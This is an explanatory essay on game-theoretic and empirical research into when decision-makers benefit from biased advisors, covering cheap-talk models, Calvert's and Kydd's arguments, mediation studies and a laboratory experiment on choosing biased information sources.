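# Why decision-makers can benefit from advisors biased against them

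## Advice, bias and the ally principle

Presidents, judges, investors and patients all make decisions about matters that other people understand better. The people who advise them often have a stake in the outcome. Economists and political scientists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, using small mathematical models, laboratory experiments and the records of courts, newspapers and legislatures. Much of the work supports the common-sense rule that people should take advice from those who share their aims. But some of it shows that under certain conditions, which can be stated quite precisely in the models, a decision-maker does better with an advisor who is biased against her.

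A head teacher who is inclined to ban phones in her school might consult two colleagues who have read the research she has no time to read. One has wanted a ban for years, and the other has always opposed one. If the opponent recommends a ban, the research is probably strong, because he is speaking against his own inclination. If the enthusiast recommends one, she learns little, since he would have done so in almost any case. The opponent's recommendation is therefore more credible, meaning that it shifts her beliefs further. But it doesn't change her decision, because she was going to ban phones anyway, whereas advice against a ban from the enthusiast might stop her. Advice is useful only if it can change the decision for the better, so the most credible advice is not always the most useful.

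In the models, the *decision-maker* is the person or body that chooses what to do and relies on others for information. The *advisor* is the better-informed party who reports or recommends but does not decide. The advisor's *bias* is the gap between what he wants done and what the decision-maker would want if she had the same information. An advisor who disagrees with her only because he has read more is not biased in this sense. Her *prior* is what she believes before getting new information, and her *default* is the option she would take without advice. The default depends on the stakes as well as the prior. For example, a head teacher who thinks that a ban would probably help may still decide against it if a failed ban would do too much harm.

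The kind of message the advisor can send also matters. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, sorts most models of direct communication into two families. In one, the advisor has *verifiable evidence*, such as a laboratory report or a signed contract, which he can withhold but not forge. In the other, he can offer only *cheap talk*, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can check, such as his opinion that the staff will cope.

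### The ally principle

The common-sense rule, which political scientists call the *ally principle*, is that a decision-maker choosing among equally competent agents does best with the one whose preferences are closest to her own. The principle comes from research on *delegation*, which means giving an agent the right to decide instead of asking for advice. A typical question is when the US Congress should leave policy to an agency, and to what sort. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, finds the principle in several such models, including David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's 1999 model and the one Bendor and Meirowitz set out in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004).

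Policies and outcomes are points on a line, and the outcome is the policy plus a random shock that only the agent observes. An agent who is given the decision corrects for the shock and gets exactly the outcome he likes best. Suppose the decision-maker's favourite point is 0 and the two available agents' are 1 and 3. The outcome will then be 1 or 3, so she prefers the closer agent. This holds whatever the exact shape of her losses, provided they grow with distance. If both agents are too far away, she makes the decision herself and the shock goes uncorrected.

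This argument requires agents who are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. Jo adds that each agent must behave like a single person, which real agencies do not. When a boss loses something by overruling a subordinate, the agency whose members' preferences are closest to those of Congress may not produce the policy closest to what Congress wants. The principle fails for delegation in other ways too. Bendor and Meirowitz examined the assumptions behind the wider literature and found that surprisingly few of its results depend on the decision-maker's dislike of risk, and that many depend on the less noticed assumption that the amount of uncertainty is the same whichever policy she considers.

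Leaders most obviously cannot count on the condition that agents be equally competent. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who has some information of her own and can pay to consult an aligned but less well-informed advisor (the ally), a better-informed but more biased one (the expert), or both. When both biases are small, she consults both. As the expert's bias grows, she drops the ally, because each additional advisor reduces how far any one message moves her decision, and a biased advisor is most tempted to lie when the lie would move the decision only slightly in his direction. The expert still tells the truth when she consults him alone. If his bias grows further, he no longer does, and she goes back to the ally. Alignment therefore still has value in this model, but the leader has to weigh it against competence, and her best choice can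 switch more than once.

Another version of the ally principle says that an agent should get more freedom the closer his preferences are to the decision-maker's. The decision-maker names a set of permitted options and lets the agent choose among them. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, trace this approach to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in 1980. This version can fail even when the other holds. Jo cites a 2004 model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which agencies have little capacity to carry out policy. The legislature there gives more discretion to a distant agency than to a close one, yet it would still pick the close one if it could choose.

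Evidence from real legislatures is mixed and indirect. Researchers lack a good measure of what agencies want, so most have tested whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive, assuming that a unified government can pick agents whose preferences are closer to its own. In Jo's review, Epstein and O'Halloran's study of important acts of Congress after the Second World War supports the ally principle, since Congress delegated less under divided government. Craig Volden's study of how US states ran a welfare programme between 1935 and 1996 found no such association. Work on the wording of state Medicaid laws in the mid-1990s gave results that Jo considers unclear.

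### What bias does to advice

An agent with the power to decide shifts the outcome by the amount of his bias. An advisor does not have that power, and a decision-maker who knows the direction of his bias can correct for it, so she may have no reason to mind it. If he always wants 5 per cent more than she does, perhaps she can take 5 per cent off his recommendation.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed why this does not work. The simplest form of their model is the *uniform-quadratic* case. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It could be the right budget for a programme, as a share of the largest budget possible. The advisor knows the truth and the decision-maker does not. She wants the budget to equal the truth, and he wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between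 the decision and the one they wanted. He sends a cheap-talk message, and she then chooses the budget.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the true number is 0.40, so he wants 0.45. If she takes his reports at face value, he will report 0.45. If she subtracts 0.05 from whatever he reports, he will report 0.50. If she subtracts more, he will exaggerate more, so no discount makes his exact reports reliable.

The advisor can still be truthful if his reports are vague. Suppose he can say only "low" for a truth below 0.13, "middle" for one between 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" for anything above that. The decision-maker then picks the midpoint of the reported range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the truth is 0.40, he wants her to pick 0.45, and saying "middle" gets him 0.30. To exaggerate, he would have to say "high" and get 0.73, which is further from what he wants. He therefore tells the truth, because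 he has no way to exaggerate slightly.

The cut-offs follow from a single condition. When the truth lies exactly on the border between two messages, the advisor must be indifferent between the decisions that they lead to. His preferred decision, the border plus b, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints. As Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, work out, this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. The upper intervals are wide because an advisor who wants more is always tempted upwards, and only a very vague "high" puts him off. Since the lengths must add up to 1 and the shortest must be greater than zero, N messages are possible only when b is below 1/(2N(N−1)). That means below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Put the other way round, the largest possible number of messages N is the smallest whole number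 not below

−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b).

The uncertainty that remains after the advice, measured as the decision-maker's average squared error, is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

If the N intervals were equal, her average squared error would be 1/(12N²). The rest of the error comes from their being unequal. With no advice, she chooses 1/2 every time, and her average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

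| Bias b | Largest number of messages N | Lengths of the intervals | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | full revelation | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

The square roots of these figures give her typical error in setting the budget, which is perhaps easier to picture. Without advice, it is about 0.29. An advisor with a bias of 0.05 reduces it to 0.13. With a bias of 0.2, he can still send two different messages, but one of them covers nine-tenths of the scale, and her typical error is 0.25, hardly better than with no advice. With a bias of 0.25 or more, he conveys nothing. The ally principle therefore carries over from delegation to advice, since every increase in bias up to 0.25 makes the advisor less informative.

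The decision-maker allows for the advisor's bias, so her decisions are correct on average for each message she hears. The bias therefore doesn't push the budget up, but it does leave her with less information. This hurts the advisor too. His expected loss equals hers plus b², so before learning the truth he would gladly bind himself to report it exactly if he could. She can avoid the loss of information by letting him decide. With b at 0.05, he would set every budget 0.05 too high, for an average squared error of 0.0025, compared with the 0.016 that his advice leaves. Foerster and Habermacher credit this comparison to Wouter Dessein, who showed in 2002 that a decision-maker often does better to hand over the decision than to rely on distorted advice, although she may prefer to keep it when their aims differ considerably.

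The figures in the table also assume that the two parties communicate in as much detail as their situation allows. Cheap talk always allows an outcome, which economists call *babbling*, in which the decision-maker ignores everything the advisor says and he therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Valsecchi's survey *Learning from Experts* (2018) describes this as a case of self-fulfilling expectations, since an expert whom nobody believes has no role. Most researchers set babbling aside because both parties prefer the most detailed conversation available. Crawford and Sobel needed the same assumption, together with some technical ones, to show that the decision-maker gains as preferences become more similar, a result that does not depend on the uniform-quadratic case. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such interval outcomes exist and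 supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The model's conclusions depend heavily on several assumptions. There is only one advisor. He has his information from the start, without effort or expense, so the decision-maker need not worry about whether he will bother to look for it. She cannot check anything he says. She knows his bias exactly, whereas in a 1985 model by Sobel, described by Valsecchi, she cannot tell whether the advisor is a friend or an enemy, and he may tell the truth for a while to build a reputation.

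The decision is also a point on a continuous scale, so any credible message that changes the decision-maker's best estimate is useful, because it changes her decision at least a little. The direction of the bias doesn't affect how informative the advisor is. An advisor who wants 0.05 less is exactly as informative as one who wants 0.05 more, but the narrow intervals are at the top of the scale instead of the bottom. Neither result carries over to a yes-or-no decision like the head teacher's, where a message can shift her beliefs a lot without changing what she does.

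### Four meanings of "biased against her"

The phrase "an advisor biased against her" covers several different situations, and results about one of them often fail for another.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisor *wants different outcomes* from the decision-maker, so the two could agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. The advisor's wishes may depend on the facts, as with the official who always wants a budget slightly above the right one, or be independent of them. Hu and Lei give the examples of a prosecutor who wants a favourable ruling whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a financial advisor who recommends whichever product pays the higher commission.

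An advisor may instead share her aims but *hold a different prior*. Two doctors may both want the patient to recover while one starts out much more confident in surgery than the other. They would recommend different treatments on the same limited evidence, which is a bias in the sense defined above, but enough evidence would normally bring them together. No amount of evidence would do that for the prosecutor. The standard models rule out differing priors by assuming that everyone starts with the same one. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows that the two kinds of bias can be equivalent when the agent's basic aim is that the choice should match the facts. A decision-maker can then achieve anything with an agent who has a suitably different prior that she could achieve with one who has an added taste for certain actions, and vice versa. With more general preferences the equivalence fails,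 and an agent who wants different things may serve her strictly better than one who believes different things.

Two advisors can also *lean against each other*, with one wanting more than the decision-maker does and the other less, even if both are fairly close to her. Valsecchi reports a 2001 result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan for two fully informed experts who speak in turn. The decision-maker never learns everything, but she always gains something from consulting both if their biases point in opposite directions.

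Finally, an advisor may *lean against her default*. Whether he does depends on what she would do without him as well as on how far apart their aims are. In a 2004 model by Li and Suen, which Valsecchi also describes, a decision-maker is inclined to reject a project and the expert even more so. He is biased by the usual measure, because his preferences differ from hers, but he is like-minded in that his bias runs in the same direction as her default. If he still favours the project, she has good reason to change her mind. An expert whose aims were equally far from hers in the other direction would be biased against her default, and if he favoured the project, she would have to ask whether he would have done so anyway.

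## Why an ally's unwelcome advice is useful: Calvert's advisor and Kydd's mediator

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, questioned the view that a good advisor is neutral. A decision-maker who already leans towards an option may do better to consult an expert who leans the same way, because that expert's advice against the option would be surprising and therefore powerful.

Psychologists had long described people who mostly consult sources that agree with them (*selective exposure*) and who gather support for a choice they already favour (*bolstering*). Calvert showed that under certain conditions a fully rational person would do both, even though these habits look like failures of reasoning. He assumed only that she wants the best expected outcome, and that her knowledge and the advice she gets are imperfect in specified ways. His result doesn't depend on biased advice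 being easier to get than neutral advice, or valuable in itself.

### How a shared leaning makes advice useful

Calvert's advisors have no aims of their own. As Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?*, each recommends one option or the other with certain probabilities, which may favour one of the options. The decision-maker therefore doesn't need to worry about their honesty and only has to work out whose recommendation could change her mind.

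Suppose the head teacher thinks it 80 per cent likely that a phone ban would help, and that a harmful ban would do as much harm as a helpful one would do good. She plans to ban phones and will drop the plan only if the chance that it would help falls below 50 per cent. She can consult one of three colleagues. If helpful and harmful bans were equally common, each colleague would be right 70 per cent of the time, but they make different mistakes.

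| Colleague | Backs a helpful ban | Backs a harmful ban | Chance that the ban would help, if he backs it | Chance that it would help, if he opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards bans | 95% | 55% | 87% | 31% |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| Leans against bans | 45% | 5% | 97% | 70% |

Only the colleague who leans towards bans can persuade her to drop the plan. He opposes it 13 times in 100. In nine of those cases the ban would have done harm, and in the other four it would have helped, so listening to him raises her share of right decisions from 80 to 85 per cent. The sceptic's approval is the most credible message in the table, since it leaves her 97 per cent sure that the ban will help, but it isn't useful because she would have gone ahead anyway.

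Calvert's argument is therefore a case for the like-minded advisor, who is useful on the rare occasions when he advises against the option they both favour. Kydd's short summary can obscure this. Kydd writes that decision-makers in Calvert's model prefer biased advisors because a statement against a known bias is highly informative. That is true, but it applies equally to a sceptic's approval, so a reader could take it as a reason to consult opponents. The word "biased" can also confuse readers, because Calvert uses it to mean leaning towards one of the options. An advisor who shares the decision-maker's leaning exactly is biased in his sense but not in the sense defined earlier.

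Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, makes the same point about strong prior beliefs. Only strong evidence can overcome them, so a person who favours one action gets little from an advisor who is quick to recommend the alternative. But Suen adds that a like-minded advisor mostly confirms what people already think, so rational people who start with different opinions can drift further apart.

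The figures above also show this. Suppose the deputy head thinks it only 20 per cent likely that a ban would help, and for the same reason consults the sceptic. If a ban would in fact help, the head teacher hears approval 95 per cent of the time and becomes more confident, while the deputy hears disapproval 55 per cent of the time and becomes less confident. If their two advisors make mistakes independently, the head and the deputy end up further apart slightly more than half the time, even though each chose the most useful advisor available. With enough further advice they would come to agree, but Suen finds that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

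The case for a like-minded advisor also depends on the decision-maker getting no more information after his advice. *Forecasted Learning*, a theoretical paper on how people choose their news, models a person who will receive more information later whatever she does now. It finds that she should still choose a source that shares her leaning if she is very certain, but if she is only moderately certain, she should choose one that leans the other way, provided the later information is powerful enough.

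Suppose the head teacher will receive an outside evaluation before she decides, that it is right 85 per cent of the time, and that a negative result would be enough to stop the ban. If she relies on the evaluation alone, she makes the right decision 85 per cent of the time. This rises to 87 per cent if she consults the like-minded colleague first, and to almost 90 per cent if she consults the sceptic first. Once the sceptic has approved the ban, she can safely disregard a negative evaluation, because it would probably be mistaken. His approval was already credible, but it becomes useful because the evaluation could otherwise have changed her mind.

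### Letterie and Swank's version

Real advisors usually care about the outcome and choose their words accordingly. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, rebuilt Calvert's argument as a game with such an advisor. A policy-maker can undertake a project or keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to everyone. The project is worth p + θ to her and a + θ to the advisor. Both know p and a, which represent their leanings. θ (theta) is the uncertain part of the project's value and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t. Only the advisor sees θ, and he can say only yes or no.

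The advisor wants the project whenever a + θ is at least 0, so he says yes when θ is at least −a. The decision-maker knows this, so she can work out that θ averages (t − a)/2 after a yes and −(t + a)/2 after a no. She adds p to that average and goes ahead if the sum is positive.

If t is 10 and p is 4, she expects the project to be worth 4 and would undertake it without advice. The table compares an advisor who is keener than she is, one who shares her leaning exactly, one who is neutral and one who is opposed.

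| Advisor's leaning a | How often he says yes | Expected worth to her after a yes | Expected worth to her after a no | What his advice adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (enthusiast) | 90% | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 4 (ally) | 70% | 7 | −3 | 0.9 |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −4 (opponent) | 30% | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent's yes is the best news she can get from any of the four, raising her estimate of the project from 4 to 11. The ally's no lowers it from 4 to −3. These two surprising recommendations are equally credible in that each shifts her estimate by 7, but only the ally's moves it below zero. When the opponent says no, she still expects the project to be worth 1, because he would have said no to many projects that she would like. So she goes ahead whatever he says.

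Since she would undertake the project anyway, advice helps her only by stopping it. The advisor says no with probability (t − a)/2t, and a project that he rejects would cost her (t + a)/2 − p on average. Multiplying the two gives the value of advice that she heeds:

[(t − p)² − (p − a)²] / 4t.

The (t − p)² term is what she would gain by knowing θ herself. The (p − a)² term is what she loses because the advisor's leaning differs from hers, so the value is greatest when a equals p. The loss depends only on the size of that difference, which is why the enthusiast and the neutral advisor are equally useful here. The enthusiast lets through some projects that are slightly bad for her, and the neutral advisor blocks some that are slightly good.

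In Letterie and Swank's model, the best advisor says yes to exactly those projects that the decision-maker would approve if she could see θ. This is the ally principle again, applied to a yes-or-no decision. Calvert's argument counts against the neutral advisor, but not in favor of one whose aims differ from the decision-maker's.

How much she loses by consulting an opponent depends on how firmly she has made up her mind. She ignores any advisor whose leaning is below 2p − t (−2 in the example). If p were 2 instead of 4, the limit would fall to −6 and the same opponent would be worth hearing. His advice would add 0.7, compared with 1.6 from an ally. An advisor who is exactly as much against the project as she is for it can change her decision only if p is less than a third of t. A policy-maker who is almost undecided does only slightly worse with such an advisor than with an ally.

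She may also get more from an opponent if she consults him repeatedly and can check his advice afterwards. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Disciplining Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis by Eng that Swank supervised, analyses a policy-maker who follows an advisor until he first misleads her and then ignores him for good. This threat works on the opponent in the table because, if she ignores him, every project goes ahead, including the ones he hates most. In Eng's model, the opponent will advise her exactly as an ally would if he gives each future decision at least about 71 per cent as much weight as the one before it. But the policy-maker must be able to find out what a rejected project would have been worth, which is feasible for an investment in shares but hardly for a policy that nobody tried.

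### When someone else has to agree

Policy-makers often know what they want to do and need advice mainly to convince others. Letterie and Swank add a parliament that must approve the project. It hears the same advice, and its median member, who casts the deciding vote, leans against the project.

Suppose that member's leaning is −4 and everyone knows it. Without advice, parliament votes the project down and the policy-maker gets nothing. Her ally cannot help her, because when he says yes, θ is only 3 on average, which is too low to win that member over. The best choice is an advisor with a leaning of 2. When he says yes, θ is 4 on average, which is just enough, and he says yes 60 per cent of the time, so her expected payoff is 4.8. Even the opponent, whose advice was worthless to her in private, now gives her an expected payoff of 3.3. He approves only 30 per cent of projects, but his approval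 persuades parliament.

The opponent's yes is now useful because parliament's decision is the one that matters and parliament refuses by default, though the yes is no more credible than before. More generally, Letterie and Swank find that the policy-maker chooses an advisor whose position is between her own and the median member's when the two are far enough apart. If she is less sure where the median member stands, she chooses someone closer to her own position. They also note that the median member has an incentive to seem more hostile than he is, because the policy-maker will then choose an advisor closer to him and he will learn more.

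Heads of government also choose advisors partly for their effect on voters and foreign governments. In *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024), a leader knows that an appointment will affect the advice he gets in a crisis, voters' opinion of how he handled it and how foreign governments behave. His aims in these three areas conflict, so an appointment that would be a mistake if only advice mattered may still be sensible.

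Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. Leaders are held to account for their foreign policy mistakes, so they particularly want to hear about a bad plan before they adopt it. Myers argues that a biased advisor's unexpected recommendation gives them a warning that a neutral advisor cannot. As in the phone example, a hawkish general who advises against an attack can dissuade a president inclined to order one, whereas a neutral official's doubts might not.

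Myers illustrates the argument with three historical examples. Cases like these can show that leaders sometimes noticed when an advisor spoke against type and took the advice more seriously because of it. They are much weaker evidence that biased advisors improve foreign policy. A historian who finds a dramatic warning from an unlikely source has selected an occasion when the advisor spoke up, and must also guess what a neutral advisor would have said. It is harder to find cases in which a like-minded advisor approved a bad plan that a neutral one would have questioned.

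### Kydd's mediator

In Calvert's model the advisor cannot lie, and in Letterie and Swank's he gains nothing by lying when his advice is heeded. Kydd studied a situation in which lying is the main problem. A mediator in an international dispute often tells one side that it must make a concession because the other side is ready to fight. If this is true and the first side believes it, the two sides may avoid a war. Kydd argued that the first side will not believe a neutral mediator, because he would say the other side was ready to fight whether or not it was true. Diplomats and many scholars have thought, on the contrary, that a mediator must be neutral to be believed.

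The game has two disputants and a mediator. One disputant, the holder, has most of what they are arguing about and would rather keep it than fight. The holder doesn't know whether the other disputant, the challenger, prefers war to leaving things as they are. The mediator has his own information about this, for example from intelligence services, but it may be wrong.

In the example Kydd used to draw his graphs, the holder has 60 per cent of a disputed territory. In a war it would have a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole territory, and fighting would cost it the equivalent of 30 per cent of the territory. The challenger's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 per cent. Half of all possible challengers therefore have a cost below 20 per cent, and these would rather fight than accept their present share.

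First, the mediator receives a signal of whether the challenger is ready to fight or reluctant. The signal is right 60 per cent of the time. He then sends the holder a cheap-talk message saying, truthfully or not, which signal he received. Finally, the holder proposes a division, and the challenger accepts it or goes to war.

The holder proposes to keep 50 per cent of the territory if it believes the challenger is reluctant, and about 42 per cent if it believes the challenger is ready to fight. The risk of war depends on both this offer and the mediator's actual signal.

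| Mediator's true signal | Risk of war if he reports "reluctant" | Risk of war if he reports "ready to fight" |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20% | 3% |
| Ready to fight | 30% | 5% |

A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will report "ready to fight" whichever signal he receives. If the signal is that the challenger is reluctant, he can cut the risk of war from 20 per cent to 3 by lying. The holder can work this out, so it ignores him, relies on its own estimate and proposes to keep 45 per cent, which carries a 12.5 per cent risk of war. A mediator who sides with the challenger is no more believable, since he wants the challenger to gain from the holder's concession as well as wanting peace.

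Now suppose the mediator also wants the holder to keep as much territory as possible. If he learns that the challenger is reluctant, he has a reason to say so, because he does not want the holder to give up territory unnecessarily. The holder can therefore trust him to say when it is safe to refuse a concession, and so believes him when he urges one.

The mediator's bias has to fall within a certain range. Suppose he minds a war as much as the holder does. With these numbers, he is honest only if he cares about the holder's share between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as the holder does. Below that range, he exaggerates the danger to keep the peace. Above it, he understates the danger because he would rather risk a war than see the holder give anything away. Kydd calls such a mediator biased because he favours one disputant. But an ideal mediator would have a value of 1 on this scale, which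 means no bias relative to the holder he is advising, so Kydd's result, like Calvert's, is about allies.

It is less clear that an honest mediator prevents wars. With the numbers above, mediation leaves the overall risk of war unchanged, although Kydd concludes from the model that it makes conflict less likely. Half the time the mediator reports "reluctant" and the risk is 20 per cent, and half the time he reports "ready to fight" and it is 5 per cent. The average is 12.5 per cent, the same as when the holder ignored him. The holder still gains, because it makes its larger concessions when they are more likely to be needed.

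This result depends on how high the challenger's cost could be. If it could be as high as 60 per cent, the challenger would be more likely to be reluctant, and an honest mediator would lower the risk of war from 25 per cent to about 22. If the cost could be no higher than 30 per cent, the holder would concede enough without a mediator to rule out war. An honest mediator would then raise the risk from zero to about 3 per cent, by sometimes encouraging the holder to offer less. A mediator who tells one side the truth makes that side better off, but whether he also makes peace more likely depends on how much that side would have conceded without him.

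### Haig and Chernomyrdin

Kydd illustrates the theory with two real mediators. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade its military government to withdraw. In a last attempt, he sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight, with American support, if there was no settlement. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. Haig was telling the truth, but he later admitted that his sympathies were with Britain, and he would have had good reason to give the same warning if Britain had been bluffing.

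In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. According to Russian sources, Slobodan Milosevic was told to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. He accepted NATO's terms. Russia was known to favour Serbia, so on Kydd's account Milosevic could believe a Russian who told him to give in.

But the two cases differ in other ways. NATO had already been bombing Serbia for many weeks, so Milosevic had better evidence of its resolve than Galtieri had of Britain's. Kydd cites a study by Andrew Stigler, who disputes both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the threat of invasion mattered. If Russia had stopped supporting Milosevic, he had a reason to give in whether or not he believed its envoy.

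Kydd assumes that the mediator has his information from the start. Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), objects that Haig presumably learned about British resolve from the British government, which wanted him to think it would fight. In Salamanca's model, the mediator has to get the information from the disputant who holds it, and he commits in advance to a rule for passing it on. The model therefore assumes that he is trustworthy, and whose side he is on makes no difference for most parameter values.

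A mediator's bias does matter when the conflict of interest is severe but the informed disputant is still unlikely to misrepresent its position. In that case, only a mediator who favors the disputant making the decision is effective. One who favors the informed disputant protects it by passing on no information. This matches Kydd's view of which side a biased mediator should be on, but not his view that a mediator needs to be biased.

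Kydd concedes that good mediators will be rare. The ideal one favours the side he is talking to and knows a lot about the other. But people usually learn about a government by working closely with it, and often come to sympathise with it. Haig knew the British well enough to judge what they would do, which also left the Argentines with no reason to trust him.

### What the statistics on mediation show

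Kydd's theory predicts that mediators who urge a concession will succeed only with the side they favour, and that this side will concede more than it would to a neutral mediator. Two early studies seemed to fit. Patrick Regan found that neutral interventions in civil conflicts were associated with longer wars than biased ones. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in international crises between 1918 and 1988, and found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally, as it would if it took an ally's warnings seriously. But many of these mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have used rewards and threats to influence their allies, so it is unclear whether the challengers believed the warnings or gave in to pressure.

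Later research on civil wars has not settled the matter. Svensson found in 2007 that mediators biased towards the government made an agreement more likely, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. Salamanca's model can explain this difference if the government is the side that has to decide on reforms without knowing how strong the rebels are. Svensson instead attributes it to each side's fear that, if it disarms, the other will break the agreement. A mediator close to the government can reassure the government about this.

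Other work contradicts Kydd. Beber concluded in 2012 that biased mediators should be less effective than impartial ones at revealing information. In a 2006 model by Rauchhaus, both kinds can be effective, but impartial mediators do better. Kydd and Rauchhaus disagree at least partly because they define "biased" differently. Kydd calls a mediator biased if he ranks the possible settlements as one of the disputants does. Rauchhaus calls him biased only if his favourite settlement lies outside the range between the two disputants' favourites, so a mediator who wants exactly what one disputant wants does not count as biased.

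Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, points out that most of this research treats the mediator as a single actor, although almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved several mediators. Menninga measured how much the biases in each team offset one another. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to bring about an agreement, but only when the team was small. A balanced team can give each side an advisor it has reason to believe, as Kydd's theory would suggest, but Menninga mainly emphasizes the team's ability to reassure each side that the other will keep its promises.

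A problem for all these studies is that mediators don't enter conflicts at random. They tend to enter the ones that the disputants have failed to settle themselves, and countries with historical ties to the disputants are more likely to offer help. A comparison of success rates can therefore make one kind of mediator look worse because he took on harder cases. The studies also lack data on what a mediator privately knew and whether the disputants believed him, which a direct test of Kydd's argument would need.

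## Choosing between biased sources: laboratory experiments

Calvert showed which advisor a rational decision-maker should consult, but not whether people actually choose that way. Economists can test this in a laboratory by telling people exactly how each source is biased and paying them for correct decisions. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) ran what they describe as the first experiment to measure how people choose between biased sources when the information helps them decide. Their design also shows that Calvert's argument has limits, because the opposed source is better in half of their problems.

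### False reports and silence

A source has a *bias by commission* if it sometimes makes false reports in favour of one side. It has a *bias by omission* if everything it reports is true, but it is more likely to withhold facts that favour one side than facts that favour the other. Charness and colleagues connect commission with cheap talk and omission with verifiable evidence.

Suppose a decision-maker has to guess whether the truth is L or R and thinks L 70 per cent likely. If she guesses L without advice, she will be right 70 per cent of the time. She can consult either a source that leans towards L or one that leans towards R, but not both.

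Under commission, the L-leaning source always reports L when L is true. When R is true, it reports R half the time and L the other half. If the decision-maker follows this source, she is right whenever L is true (70 times in 100) and in half of the cases when R is true (another 15), so she is right 85 per cent of the time. The R-leaning source always reports R when R is true, but also reports R half the time when L is true. It therefore reports R 65 times in 100, and R is true in only 30 of those cases. L is still slightly more likely after a report of R, so she should guess L whatever this source reports, and she is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as without a report.

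Under omission, suppose each source reveals the truth half the time when the truth favours its own side, and is otherwise silent. The L-leaning source can then tell her only that L is true, which she had already assumed. Its silence makes R more likely, but not enough to change her guess, so she is right 70 per cent of the time. The R-leaning source reveals R 15 times in 100. She switches to R in those cases, always correctly, and guesses L in the rest, so she is right 85 per cent of the time.

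| Source | Correct decisions, bias by commission | Correct decisions, bias by omission |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded (leans towards L) | 85% | 70% |
| Opposed (leans towards R) | 70% | 85% |

The two better sources in the table give her the same information. Each reports R in half the cases when R is true, and never when R is false. In the remaining cases, one reports L and the other reports nothing, but she guesses L either way.

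A decision-maker should therefore choose a source she can trust when it contradicts her default. If sources can make false reports, she should choose the like-minded one, since it never makes a false report against its own side. If sources can stay silent but not lie, she can trust any message she gets, and the opposed source is more likely to tell her that her default is wrong.

The head teacher who is inclined to ban phones should choose which colleague to ask based on whether she can check what she hears. If her colleagues only summarise research that she has no time to read, she should ask the enthusiast for bans. If they have to hand over the studies themselves, she should ask the opponent, who will gladly show her the schools where a ban failed. The opponent is then more useful to her than an ally, even though she expects no other evidence and needs nobody else's agreement. But the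 sources in this example follow fixed rules and already have their information. An advisor who has to search for evidence, and can hide what he finds, raises further problems.

### What people chose

Charness and colleagues recruited 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, a participant saw an urn of 20 orange and green balls and guessed the colour of one ball drawn at random. The more common colour made up 70, 75 or 80 per cent of the balls. Before guessing, the participant chose one of two computerised advisors with opposite biases and could see exactly how often each advisor would send each message.

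Six of the choices involved bias by commission, and each advisor misreported 30 per cent of the balls of the colour it was biased against. The other six involved bias by omission, and each advisor revealed 70 per cent of the balls of its favoured colour and 30 per cent of the others. When 70 per cent of the balls were one colour, a participant who made the best use of the advice would be right 91 per cent of the time with the better advisor and 79 per cent with the worse one, under either kind of bias. A correct guess in a randomly selected round paid $10, and participants' total earnings averaged $21.50.

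Participants chose the better advisor 64 per cent of the time under commission, but only 52 per cent of the time under omission, barely above chance. They did understand the task, since they chose the more accurate advisor 89 per cent of the time in two further problems where both advisors were biased in the same direction.

The mistakes were systematic. Charness and colleagues compared each person's twelve choices with four simple rules, allowing up to two departures, and matched 70 per cent of the participants to a rule. Fewer than 8 per cent would have matched if everyone had chosen at random. The last column of the table shows how much better people did than if they had always guessed the more common colour, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

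| Rule | Choice under commission | Choice under omission | Share of matched participants | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Like-minded | Opposed | 35% | 91% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Like-minded | Like-minded | 35% | 43–48% |
| Contradiction-seeking | Opposed | Opposed | 17% | 43–48% |
| Certainty-seeking | Opposed | Like-minded | 13% | 19% |

The 64 per cent success rate under commission overstates how well people understood the problem, because those who always chose the like-minded advisor also got these choices right.

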